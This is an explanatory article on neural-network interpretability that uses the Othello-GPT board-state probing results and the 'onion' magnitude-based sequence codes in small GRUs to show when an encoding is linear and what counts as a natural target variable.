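# Nonlinear encodings in neural networks that no natural choice of target variable makes linear

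## What does it mean for a network to encode something linearly?

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long intermediate lists of numbers, called hidden states. Much of interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of networks, is finding out what hidden states contain. The usual method is linear, meaning that researchers look for a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state that tracks some fact, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a square on a game board is empty.

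Sometimes no weighted sum of a network's activations recovers a fact, even though the network behaves as if it had that fact. The network may encode the fact in a form that no weighted sum can recover, called a nonlinear encoding. Or it may encode a closely related fact linearly, in which case the researchers looked for the wrong one. The second explanation turned out to be right in the best-known case, a network that plays the board game Othello. If an encoding instead stayed nonlinear under every reasonable choice of what to look for, that would matter for the many tools that assume linearity.

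### Hidden states, probes and directions

A hidden state of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, but two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Suppose a network keeps track of a lamp and a door. Its hidden state starts at (0, 0), and the network adds the vector (2, 1) if the lamp is on and (−1, 2) if the door is open.

| Lamp | Door | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | 2h₁ + h₂ | −h₁ + 2h₂ | Exactly one true? |
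|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | closed | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no |
| on | closed | (2, 1) | 5 | 0 | yes |
| off | open | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | yes |
| on | open | (1, 3) | 5 | 5 | no |

The target variable is the quantity a researcher tries to read from the hidden state. To read it, the researcher trains a probe, a small model that predicts the target variable from hidden states while the network stays fixed. A linear probe scores each possible answer by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and adding a constant, then picks the answer with the highest score. For the lamp, weights of 2 and 1 give a sum of 5 when it is on and 0 when it is off, whatever the state of the door, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two cases. Weights of −1 and 2 do the same for the door, so both facts are linearly decodable.

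The vector (2, 1) is the lamp's direction. Moving the hidden state along it switches the lamp's encoded state without changing the door's score. The lamp probe's weights equal the lamp's direction here because the lamp's and door's directions are perpendicular, but in general the weights and the direction differ. A variable with more than two values may need several directions. Their linear combinations form a subspace, which can be a line, a plane, or something larger.

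A third target variable is whether exactly one of the two facts is true, which is the exclusive-or of lamp and door. No linear probe can compute it. The two "yes" states, (2, 1) and (−1, 2), add up to (1, 3), and so do the two "no" states, (0, 0) and (1, 3). Any weighted sum plus a constant therefore gives both pairs the same total score. A working probe would need both "yes" scores above some threshold and both "no" scores below it, so the "yes" total would have to be higher. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

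The hidden state still contains the exclusive-or of the two facts. The quantity s = (h₁ + 3h₂)/5 counts how many of the facts are true, and s − 2·max(0, s − 1) equals 1 when exactly one is true and 0 otherwise. The max(0, ·) step is a standard nonlinearity in neural networks, so a probe with one such unit can compute the exclusive-or, which no linear probe can do. The same four hidden states therefore encode the lamp and the door linearly but their exclusive-or nonlinearly, so an encoding is linear only with respect to a particular target variable.

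### Reading out and use

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses the fact. The probe may have picked up a by-product of some other computation, and a powerful probe may even compute the fact on its own. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives the extreme case of a probe so large that it recovers the network's input from the hidden state and computes the answer from that input.

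Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by changing the hidden state so that the probe gives a different answer, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes to match. In the toy example, subtracting the lamp's direction from (1, 3) leaves (−1, 2). If later steps use the lamp's direction, the output should now be the one for a dark room with an open door. If the output doesn't change, either the network doesn't use the information the probe found, or the edit missed a second copy of it elsewhere in the network.

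### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the general claim its current form. They call a representation linear if features, which are loosely the properties of the input that the network tracks, correspond to directions. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the hidden state is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, as with the lamp and the door. The features may be highly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from features to hidden state has to be linear. The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that networks represent features this way.

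We might expect networks to encode features linearly because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and one matrix multiplication can pick out any feature that has its own direction. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network with several layers can write and read nonlinear codes, but they expect such codes to be inefficient. They add that whether a representation is linear depends on what we take the features to be.

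Their formula describes how a hidden state is built from features, while a linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates can recover a feature. Both kinds of linearity are present in the toy example, but one can occur without the other, for instance when a network packs more features into a hidden state than it has dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the hypothesis into the claim that features are linearly embedded and the claim that they can be linearly decoded.

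The phrase has spread quickly, but its meaning has not become clearer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used it up to 2022, some of them about other subjects, and 612 by December 2025. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) pointed out that the usual wording covers two different claims. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses have linear representations, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority do. Smith regards the weak form as well supported but the strong form as speculative, because a growing collection of linear examples is little evidence about the features that nobody has found yet.

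The survey treats the strong form as the testable one, because a single feature with an inherently nonlinear representation would contradict it, while hardly any result could contradict the claim that some features are linear. One counterexample is enough only if the strong form covers "all" features. Smith's alternative, "the vast majority", would survive several, so judging it requires knowing how common such features are.

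### The Othello case

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Every move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, so a square can change colour many times. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

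To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's hidden states of 512 numbers. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. Linear probes on an untrained network with random weights had an error rate of 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. But probes with one nonlinear hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one.

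Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used the board state. They adjusted the hidden states step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one square changed, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore used a board state that linear probes could not find, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

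This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but specialists disagreed about it. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something on top of a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the Othello paper, thought the code itself was nonlinear.

Nanda found a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same two squares with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. Black plays the odd moves, so Nanda trained one linear probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. Both were close to perfect, and each was nearly the negative of the other. The model represented discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white.

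Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, put this to a systematic test on the same network. At their best layers, the probes scored as follows:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The first figure is somewhat below the 79.6% implied by Li and colleagues' error rate, but this difference matters less than the gap of at least 20 percentage points between either figure and 99.6%. With the new labels, a linear probe did slightly better than the nonlinear probe had with the old ones.

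The new labels also worked for editing the model. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the hidden state at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the older, more elaborate method and 2.72 with no edit. The model may rely on more than the board. Late in the game, it often computes the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it may have a simpler way to find them when the board is nearly full. Editing the board state still changed its late-game predictions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

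*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) later confirmed the linear result on the same model, again with 99% accuracy from linear probes and near-zero errors after edits, even edits that changed several squares at once. It also reports that a smaller set of vectors for squares and labels generates the 192 directions, one for each pairing of a square with a label.

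### Why the labels mattered

The algebra is that of the lamp and the door. For a given disc, let m be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = m × t.

When black is to move, "mine" means black, so c equals m. When white is to move, c equals −m. Suppose the hidden state has a direction along which it stores m. A probe for colour that relies on this direction will be right on all of black's turns and wrong on all of white's. A second direction that stores t does not help, because the four combinations of m and t then sit at the corners of a parallelogram, with the black cases at two opposite corners and the white cases at the other two, and no straight line separates them. Colour is the exclusive-or of the two stored variables. A nonlinear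 probe can multiply them, and Nanda suspects that the original probe did this.

The algebra is symmetric between "mine" and "black". Because t × t = 1, it is also true that m = c × t. If a network stored colour and turn along separate directions, a linear probe for "mine" or "yours" would fail in the same way, and a researcher who started with those labels would report that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

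The linear probe for black and white scored 75%, well above chance, but this was no sign that it had found part of the board code. Most of the score comes from empty squares, which have the same label under either scheme. On average, a little under half the squares are empty during a game, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a baseline built from the moves alone, which took account of who had placed each disc and how long ago but did not work out any flips. The baseline reached 80%, more than the 74% of a linear probe for black and white on the model's hidden states. The linear probe for mine and theirs reached 99%, compared with 81% for the corresponding baseline.

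So changing the target from absolute to relative colour removed the nonlinearity without altering the network. Li and colleagues' measurements remained valid, as did their finding that the model uses a representation of the board. But the failure of a linear probe had not shown that the code was nonlinear.

Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described equally well as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula. The researchers conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

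In a network trained on Othello, the encoding of the board looked nonlinear when squares were labelled "black" or "white", but linear when they were labelled "mine" or "yours". If relabelling always worked this way, no evidence could count against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, since its defenders could answer each apparent counterexample with a new variable. Some encodings may stay nonlinear however they are relabelled. The survey by Lee, Canby and colleagues lists several reported counterexamples, including the "onion" representations of small recurrent networks, which mark a token's place in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction.

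## How can a recurrent network store a sequence by magnitude?

Onion representations arise in networks that read a sequence one token at a time and later have to reproduce it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) named them in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Each token adds a vector to the hidden state. A given token's vector keeps roughly the same direction at every position, but each vector added is shorter than the one before. The network can therefore find the first token, subtract its vector, find the second token in what remains, and so on, like someone peeling an onion.

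### Recurrent networks and gates

A recurrent neural network has a single hidden state of fixed size, which it updates each time it reads a token. If xₜ is the vector for the token at step t, the new state is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), with the same function f at every step. The state must hold any information about earlier tokens that later steps will use, because the network has no other access to those tokens. A transformer such as Othello-GPT can instead use separate vectors for all the earlier tokens.

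The onion networks use a kind of update called the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. Four equations define it:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Update gate | zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z) |
| Reset gate | rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r) |
| Candidate | uₜ = tanh(W_h xₜ + U_h(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_h) |
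| New state | hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ |

The network learns the matrices W and U and the constants b. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel, where a channel is one coordinate of the hidden state.

The candidate is the proposed new content, and the reset gate controls how much the old state influences it. The update gate then sets, for each channel separately, how much of the candidate enters. At 0 the channel keeps its old value, at 1 it takes the candidate's value, and in between it mixes the two, so taking more of the candidate means keeping less of the old value. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares the gate to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. If a channel holds 0.5, the candidate is −0.7 and the gate is at 0.25, the new value is 0.75 ×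 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.2.

Cho and colleagues defined the update gate so that a value near 1 keeps the old state, which is the reverse of the definition Csordás and colleagues use. Csordás and colleagues also print hₜ instead of hₜ₋₁ inside the gates and the candidate. This must be a slip, because the network needs both to compute hₜ.

### The repeat task

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat a sequence of tokens. The network reads 1 to 9 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 30, with repeats allowed. It then reads a special marker and has to reproduce the tokens in their original order. It decodes autoregressively, so each token it produces becomes its next input. The network uses the same weights for reading and writing.

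There are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens, and the training data contained one million, so a network could not succeed by memorising whole sequences. When the marker arrives, the state after the last token, a single vector, has to contain all the information about the sequence.

The network could organise that vector by giving each position its own set of directions, with 30 for the first token, another 30 for the second, and so on. Nine positions would then need 270 directions that the network can tell apart, which is a lot for a hidden state of 64 numbers. An onion representation needs only 30, one for each possible token, because it reuses them at every position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks learn it because it needs fewer directions.

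### A toy model

To show the idea on its own, the researchers also built a toy model with no gates. It consists of a memory vector h, which starts at zero, and a separate number s, the current scale. While the model reads, s takes the values 1, γ, γ², and so on, with γ fixed at 0.4. At each step the model adds s times the token's vector to the memory. After L tokens the memory is

h = x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + … + γᴸ⁻¹x_L.

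When the writing begins, s jumps to −1 and then shrinks in magnitude as before, to −γ, −γ² and so on. At each step, a linear layer scores all 30 tokens, and the model outputs the one with the highest score. It then receives that token as input and adds s times the token's vector. Since s is now negative, this subtracts the vector at exactly the scale at which it was added. Training adjusts only the token vectors and the linear layer. All five trained copies had perfect accuracy on the validation sequences.

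Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and that a token's score is its coefficient in h. For the sequence A, B, B, the memory is A + 0.4B + 0.16B, or A + 0.56B. A has the higher score, so the model writes A and subtracts it, leaving 0.56B. B now has the highest score, so the model writes B and subtracts 0.4B, leaving 0.16B. It then writes B again and subtracts 0.16B, leaving zero. The two Bs share a direction, so they merge into one coefficient, but the model still recovers both because the scale determines how much it subtracts each time.

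This works only if the first token outscores every other token, whatever the rest of the sequence is. The worst case is a sequence whose later tokens are all the same, because their scales then add up along one direction. For a sequence of any length, their total stays below

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ),

and this is at most 1 when γ is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, a long enough run of identical tokens will outscore the first one. With γ = 0.6, the sequence A, B, B still works, because B scores 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96. But in A, B, B, B the score of B is 1.176, and the model would write B first. After the model has removed the first token, what remains is a shorter sum of the same form multiplied by γ, so the same condition covers all the later steps.

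The toy model needs a γ below 0.5 because at exactly 0.5 the margin shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Capping the sequence at nine tokens raises the limit only to about 0.501. With γ = 0.4, the later tokens can never add up to more than two thirds of the current one. A smaller γ would leave a wider margin but make the scales tiny sooner.

### Three tokens in one number

The smallest version of the code has only two possible tokens, +1 and −1, and a hidden state of one number. Three tokens b₁, b₂ and b₃ give

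h = b₁ + 0.4·b₂ + 0.16·b₃.

The eight possible sequences give eight different values, from lowest to highest:

| h | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.56 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1.24 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −0.76 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −0.44 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.44 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.76 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1.24 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1.56 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Decoding h = 0.76 starts with its sign, which is positive, so b₁ is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, which is negative, so b₂ is −1. Subtracting 0.4 × (−1) leaves 0.16, which is positive, so b₃ is +1. The sequence is +1, −1, +1, as in the table.

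A linear probe can't do this. When the hidden state is a single number h and the target has two values, a linear probe can only give one answer above a threshold on h and the other below it. For b₁, a threshold at 0 is right in all eight cases. For b₂, the correct answers from the lowest h to the highest are −, −, +, +, −, −, +, +. A threshold at −1 gets six of the eight right, the two below it and four of the six above, and no other threshold does better. For b₃, the correct answers alternate, so the best threshold gets five of the eight right, one more than a probe that always gives the same answer.

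Each sequence has its own value of h, so h determines b₂ and b₃. A probe with three thresholds, at −1, 0 and 1, would recover b₂ perfectly, but it would need seven to recover b₃. The number roughly doubles with each position, so reading the ninth token directly from h would take 511 thresholds. Peeling needs only one comparison per token, because after each subtraction the next token determines the sign.

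### From closing gates to shrinking scales

The toy model has its scales built in, but a GRU has to produce them with its update gate. Take a single channel, and suppose that the candidate depends only on the current token, which is the case when the reset gate is close to 0. Token j enters the state with weight zⱼ, and every later update multiplies that weight by one minus the gate value at that step. Its weight in the final state is therefore

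sⱼ = zⱼ × (1 − zⱼ₊₁) × (1 − zⱼ₊₂) × … × (1 − z_L).

Each update shrinks all the earlier tokens by the same factor. The ratio between two neighbouring tokens is therefore settled as soon as the second of them has entered:

sⱼ₊₁ / sⱼ = zⱼ₊₁ / (zⱼ × (1 − zⱼ₊₁)).

To make this ratio 0.4 at every step, the gate can start near 1 (almost fully open) and then fall to about 0.286, 0.103 and 0.039. After three tokens the weights are 0.641, 0.256 and 0.103. Dividing them by 0.641 gives 1, 0.4 and 0.16, the scales of the toy model. The gate must close gradually because, if it stayed at 0.6 throughout, the weights would be 0.096, 0.24 and 0.6, and the newest token would have the largest weight instead of the oldest.

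This kind of gradual closing, in all channels at once, led Csordás and colleagues to the idea of onion representations. The channels need not close at exactly the same rate, so in general the scaling factor is a vector with one number for each channel. If the rates differ, a token's vector also turns slightly from one position to the next, so its direction is only roughly constant.

The same update can also subtract. Suppose the state is 0.641A + 0.256B + 0.103C and the network has just written A. If the candidate is −A and the gate is 0.39 in every channel, the update scales the old A term to 0.61 × 0.641 = 0.39, and the candidate cancels it. This leaves about 0.156B + 0.063C. B and C shrink by the same factor, so B is now the largest term and C is still 0.4 times as large as B. To remove B next, the gate needs to be about 0.135. The toy model changes the sign of its scale by rule when it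 starts writing, whereas a GRU has to learn to produce candidates of the opposite sign after the marker.

### Why each output has to come back

Before the first output, the hidden state is a mixture of all the tokens. The output layer scores each token, and the network outputs the one with the highest score. Feeding this token back gives the network that token's vector alone, which it can then subtract from the hidden state. Without the feedback, the largest token would still be in the state at the next step, and the network's own update would have to identify which of the 30 tokens it had just output and cancel it.

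Peeling also carries errors forward to later tokens. If noise made the network misread the first token of h = 0.76 as −1, the network would add 1 instead of subtracting 1. The remainder would be 1.76, and the network would read every later token as +1, regardless of what was stored.

### Which orders of recall the code allows

Because the oldest token is stored with the largest magnitude, the code suits recall in the original order. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, identify it with the primacy gradient from memory research, in which each item in a list has a weaker trace than the one before.

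If the newest token is largest, the code suits recall in reverse order, as in a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. Theorists had encoded a stack in one number long before anyone looked for such codes in trained networks. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) describes a version from Siegelmann and Sontag in 1992. To put a 0 or a 1 on the stack, the network divides the stored number by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. Starting from an empty stack at 0, putting on a 1 gives 0.75, and then putting on a 0 gives 0.1875 + 0.25 = 0.4375. A number below 0.5 means the top item is a 0. To remove that 0, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which restores 0.75.

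A GRU cannot carry out this removal as described. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) points out that a GRU's gates stay below 1 and its candidates between −1 and 1, so it cannot multiply its state by a number like 4. The paper's construction instead lets the whole code shrink as the network runs, so removing an item never requires enlarging the rest. Peeling similarly leaves the remaining tokens small and makes the next subtraction smaller to match. The output layer only has to find the highest score, so small scores work as well as large ones as long as the layer's constants are small.

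Neither arrangement lets a network read a token from the middle of a sequence directly. In an onion representation, the network must identify and remove the six tokens with larger magnitudes before it can read the seventh, because no direction is reserved for position seven. Csordás and colleagues therefore describe the code as well suited to recall in order or in reverse, but not as a general memory that can be read at any position. They leave open whether it would be useful for more complex tasks.

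### How precision limits the length

With exact arithmetic, one number can hold a sequence of any length. Computers round numbers, which limits the length in practice. In the toy model, the ninth token enters at a scale of only 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (2017) notes that when a fraction represents the contents of a stack, even a small disturbance changes those contents.

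Take the one-number code again, with tokens of +1 and −1. The state can lie between 1 and 2, and in that range a number format with p bits of precision rounds away any addition smaller than 2⁻ᵖ. Each new token is 0.4 times the size of the last, so it uses up log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.32 bits. This gives the following limits:

| Format | Bits of precision | Smallest addition that survives | Most tokens at γ = 0.4 |
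|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0039 | 7 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.00049 | 9 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 0.00000006 | 19 |

Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 trades precision for a wider range of magnitudes. The ninth token barely survives rounding in float16 and is lost completely in bfloat16, even when the earlier tokens partly cancel and leave the state at its smallest, about 0.33. The limits in the table are also optimistic, because rounding errors from the earlier additions accumulate. Momeni and colleagues point to a related weakness, that a decaying scale by itself squeezes the late positions together. In the toy model, the first two scales are 0.6 apart, but the eighth and ninth are only 0.001 apart.

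A hidden state with many channels is less restricted. Floating-point numbers are precise relative to their own size, so both 16-bit formats can store 0.00066 accurately on its own. It is lost only when it shares a channel with a number near 1. Tokens whose vectors lie mainly in different channels interfere less, although a repeated token always shares channels with its earlier copy. Csordás and colleagues found that their networks used the code easily even in bfloat16, perhaps because several channels carry the same information and can compensate for each other's errors. The researchers do not know how long a sequence such a network could store.

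## What did the experiments on small recurrent networks find?

The toy model shows that a network can store a sequence by magnitude, but not that training leads a network to do so. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained GRUs of six sizes on the repeat task and tested three hypotheses about their hidden states. A hidden state might have a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, or the same directions at every position with different scales. The largest networks fitted the first hypothesis, while the smallest fitted only the third.

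### The trained networks

The hidden states had 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers, and the researchers trained five networks of each size. Training took up to 40,000 steps, each on a batch of 256 sequences, and penalised errors only while the network was writing. The test used 5,000 sequences absent from training and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right. On average, the networks of size 48 got 95% of the sequences right and those of size 64 got 97%. All the larger ones reached 100% after rounding.

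### How distributed alignment search works

Csordás and colleagues looked for subspaces using interchange interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then copies part of the source's hidden state into the base's hidden state and lets the network finish. If the copied part holds a particular variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

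The hard part is knowing what to copy, because a variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

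The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying h₁ from the source changes it to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is no. If h₁ held the first input, the copy would have turned the base into (1, 1), and the output would have been yes. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees puts each input in its own coordinate. Copying the first of these coordinates from the source and then undoing the rotation gives the right output.

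Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent so that as many swaps as possible produce the predicted output. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) made these numbers learnable too. Csordás and colleagues needed something similar because a network might use more coordinates for the first position, which every sequence fills, than for the ninth, which only one sequence in nine fills. Their version learns a table that assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. The unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as the length of the sequence.

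A high score on such a test is good evidence that the subspaces exist, since the swaps change what the network does. A low score is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues warn, DAS may fail to find an alignment that exists.

### One subspace for each position

To build a test case, the researchers drew a target sequence, such as B D A C, and selected each position with a probability of one half. If they selected the first and third positions, the base had random tokens there, as in X D Y C, and the source had random tokens at the other two, as in B P A Q. If each position has its own subspace, copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from source to base should make the network write B D A C.

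The swaps worked in every case at size 1,024, in 91% of cases at size 512, in 18% at size 256, in 1% at size 128, and in none at sizes 64 and 48. The gates of a network of size 1,024 show how it separates the positions. Different channels close at different times, and each channel closes sharply, so it keeps the content it had at that moment.

The low scores alone do not show that the code was nonlinear. At size 256, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the hidden state 89% of the time, although only 18% of the swaps worked. A linear probe can use overlapping directions, as long as the right token gets the highest score at each position. DAS is stricter because it needs perpendicular subspaces, so that it can swap one without disturbing the others. The test was also demanding because it changed about half the positions at once and counted a case as a failure if a single token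 was wrong.

### One subspace for each pair of tokens

Csordás and colleagues next changed the target variable from the token at each position to the pair of tokens at each two neighbouring positions, such as 2 and 3. A network that stores pairs can use its own output to find its place in the sequence. After writing D, for example, it can find the stored pair that begins with D and write that pair's second token.

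A network can't solve the task by storing pairs alone, because a repeated token makes them ambiguous. In D A D C, for example, two pairs begin with D. Nine tokens drawn at random from a set of 30 are all different only about 26% of the time, so a network that stores pairs must also have some way of handling repeats.

Most tokens belong to two pairs, so changing one token requires copying two subspaces. The source must also have the same neighbouring tokens as the base, or the swap would change those as well. With this new target, 97% of the swaps worked at size 256, 54% at size 128, and only 1% at each of sizes 64 and 48.

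Switching from single positions to pairs is like relabelling the Othello board from "black" to "mine", but here it helps only at the middle sizes. Even there, the improvement may be overstated, because the test for pairs changed one token at a time while the test for single positions changed about half of them. The researchers limited the pair test to one token because changing more would have meant copying most of the source's hidden state, which would have made the test too easy. They did not report a one-token version of the test for single positions. This difference matters less for networks of the two smallest sizes, because they failed the pair test even with one token changed, and Csordás and colleagues argue that a network with a subspace for each position would pass it.

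A successful swap also doesn't prove that a network treats the pair as a unit. Geiger and colleagues found that a language model's subspace that seemed to hold whether one word entails another in fact held the identities of the two words. A subspace that seems to hold a pair of tokens could likewise hold two single tokens whose directions overlap too much for DAS to separate them.

### The onion intervention

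To test the third hypothesis, which the gradually closing gates of the small networks had suggested, the researchers wrote a different kind of edit. To replace the token at position j, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both at the scale for that position:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E_new − E_old)

sⱼ = g ⊙ γʲ + jβ + b

Here h is the hidden state after the last token, and h′ is the edited state. E_new and E_old are vectors for the two tokens, and sⱼ is the scaling factor. The researchers kept the GRU fixed and trained the token vectors from scratch, along with g, γ, β and b, each of which has one number per channel.

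If g is 2.5, γ is 0.4, and β and b are 0 in every channel, the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.4 and 0.16, as in the toy model. Changing the sequence A, B, C to A, C, C then means adding 0.4(C − B) to the hidden state. This turns A + 0.4B + 0.16C into A + 0.56C, which is the toy model's code for A, C, C.

The edit worked in 83% of cases at size 48 and 87% at size 64, where both kinds of subspace had failed. The three tests compare as follows, with each figure the average of five networks:

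| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the repeat task | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap, one subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap, one subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The paper's introduction lists networks of size 128 among those that store tokens in a linear subspace for each position. The table contradicts this, since only 1% of single-position swaps worked at that size. Even swaps of pairs worked only about half the time, so size 128 is better described as an intermediate case.

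The onion edit outperformed the swap with fewer parameters to fit. At size 64, it has 34 for each channel, or 2,176 in total, while the swap's rotation of 64 coordinates has 2,016 free parameters and the table that assigns coordinates to positions adds another 640. But the onion edit is given the token to remove and the token to add, whereas a swap has to get the new token from the source's hidden state. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of their token vectors comes from outside the network. Their result shows that changing a token shifts the state by nearly the same vector whatever the other tokens are, and that one short formula gives the shift for all nine positions.

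A control fixed both γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell to 21%. With those values the formula becomes sⱼ = g + j + b, so the scale still changes by equal steps from one position to the next. Because the token vectors can absorb any constant factor, the control can represent practically any scale that grows or shrinks in equal steps. The drop therefore suggests that the small networks need a scale that changes by something closer to a constant ratio, as expected with an onion representation. The control does not measure how well an edit would work with the same scale at every position.

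A more serious problem is that the onion edit also works on the largest networks (last row of the table), which have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the gates close. In every network, the gates start open and close as the sequence goes on. The edit can give each channel its own rate of decay, so it can combine fast and slow channels to imitate a network whose channels close at different times. A successful onion edit is therefore not enough to identify an onion representation. At sizes 48 and 64, the case for one also depends on both subspace tests failing and on the gates closing together.

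The same flexibility means that a token's vector may point in different directions at different positions, because unequal decay rates would rotate it. The researchers describe each token as having the same direction at every position, but they don't report the learned decay rates or the angles between a token's vectors at different positions.

### Reading the sequence with probes

The researchers also trained five kinds of probe to recover the sequence from the hidden state after the last token. A linear probe and a multilayer probe, which has a nonlinear hidden layer, predicted all the tokens at once. Two GRU probes predicted the tokens one at a time, one with its own outputs fed back and the other without. The fifth, the onion probe, predicted a token, subtracted that token's vector at a learned scale, and repeated this on what remained.

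For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of networks that never received their own outputs. While writing, these networks received only a blank token at each step. The table gives the accuracy of each probe on networks of size 64:

| Probe | Networks trained with feedback | Networks trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
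| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Only the two probes that reuse their own predictions did well on the networks trained with feedback. The GRU probe with feedback has the same design as the original network, so its score mainly shows that the decoding is easy to relearn. The onion probe is more informative because it removes one token at a time by an explicit rule. But its classifier has a nonlinear hidden layer, which makes it more powerful than the toy model's linear output layer.

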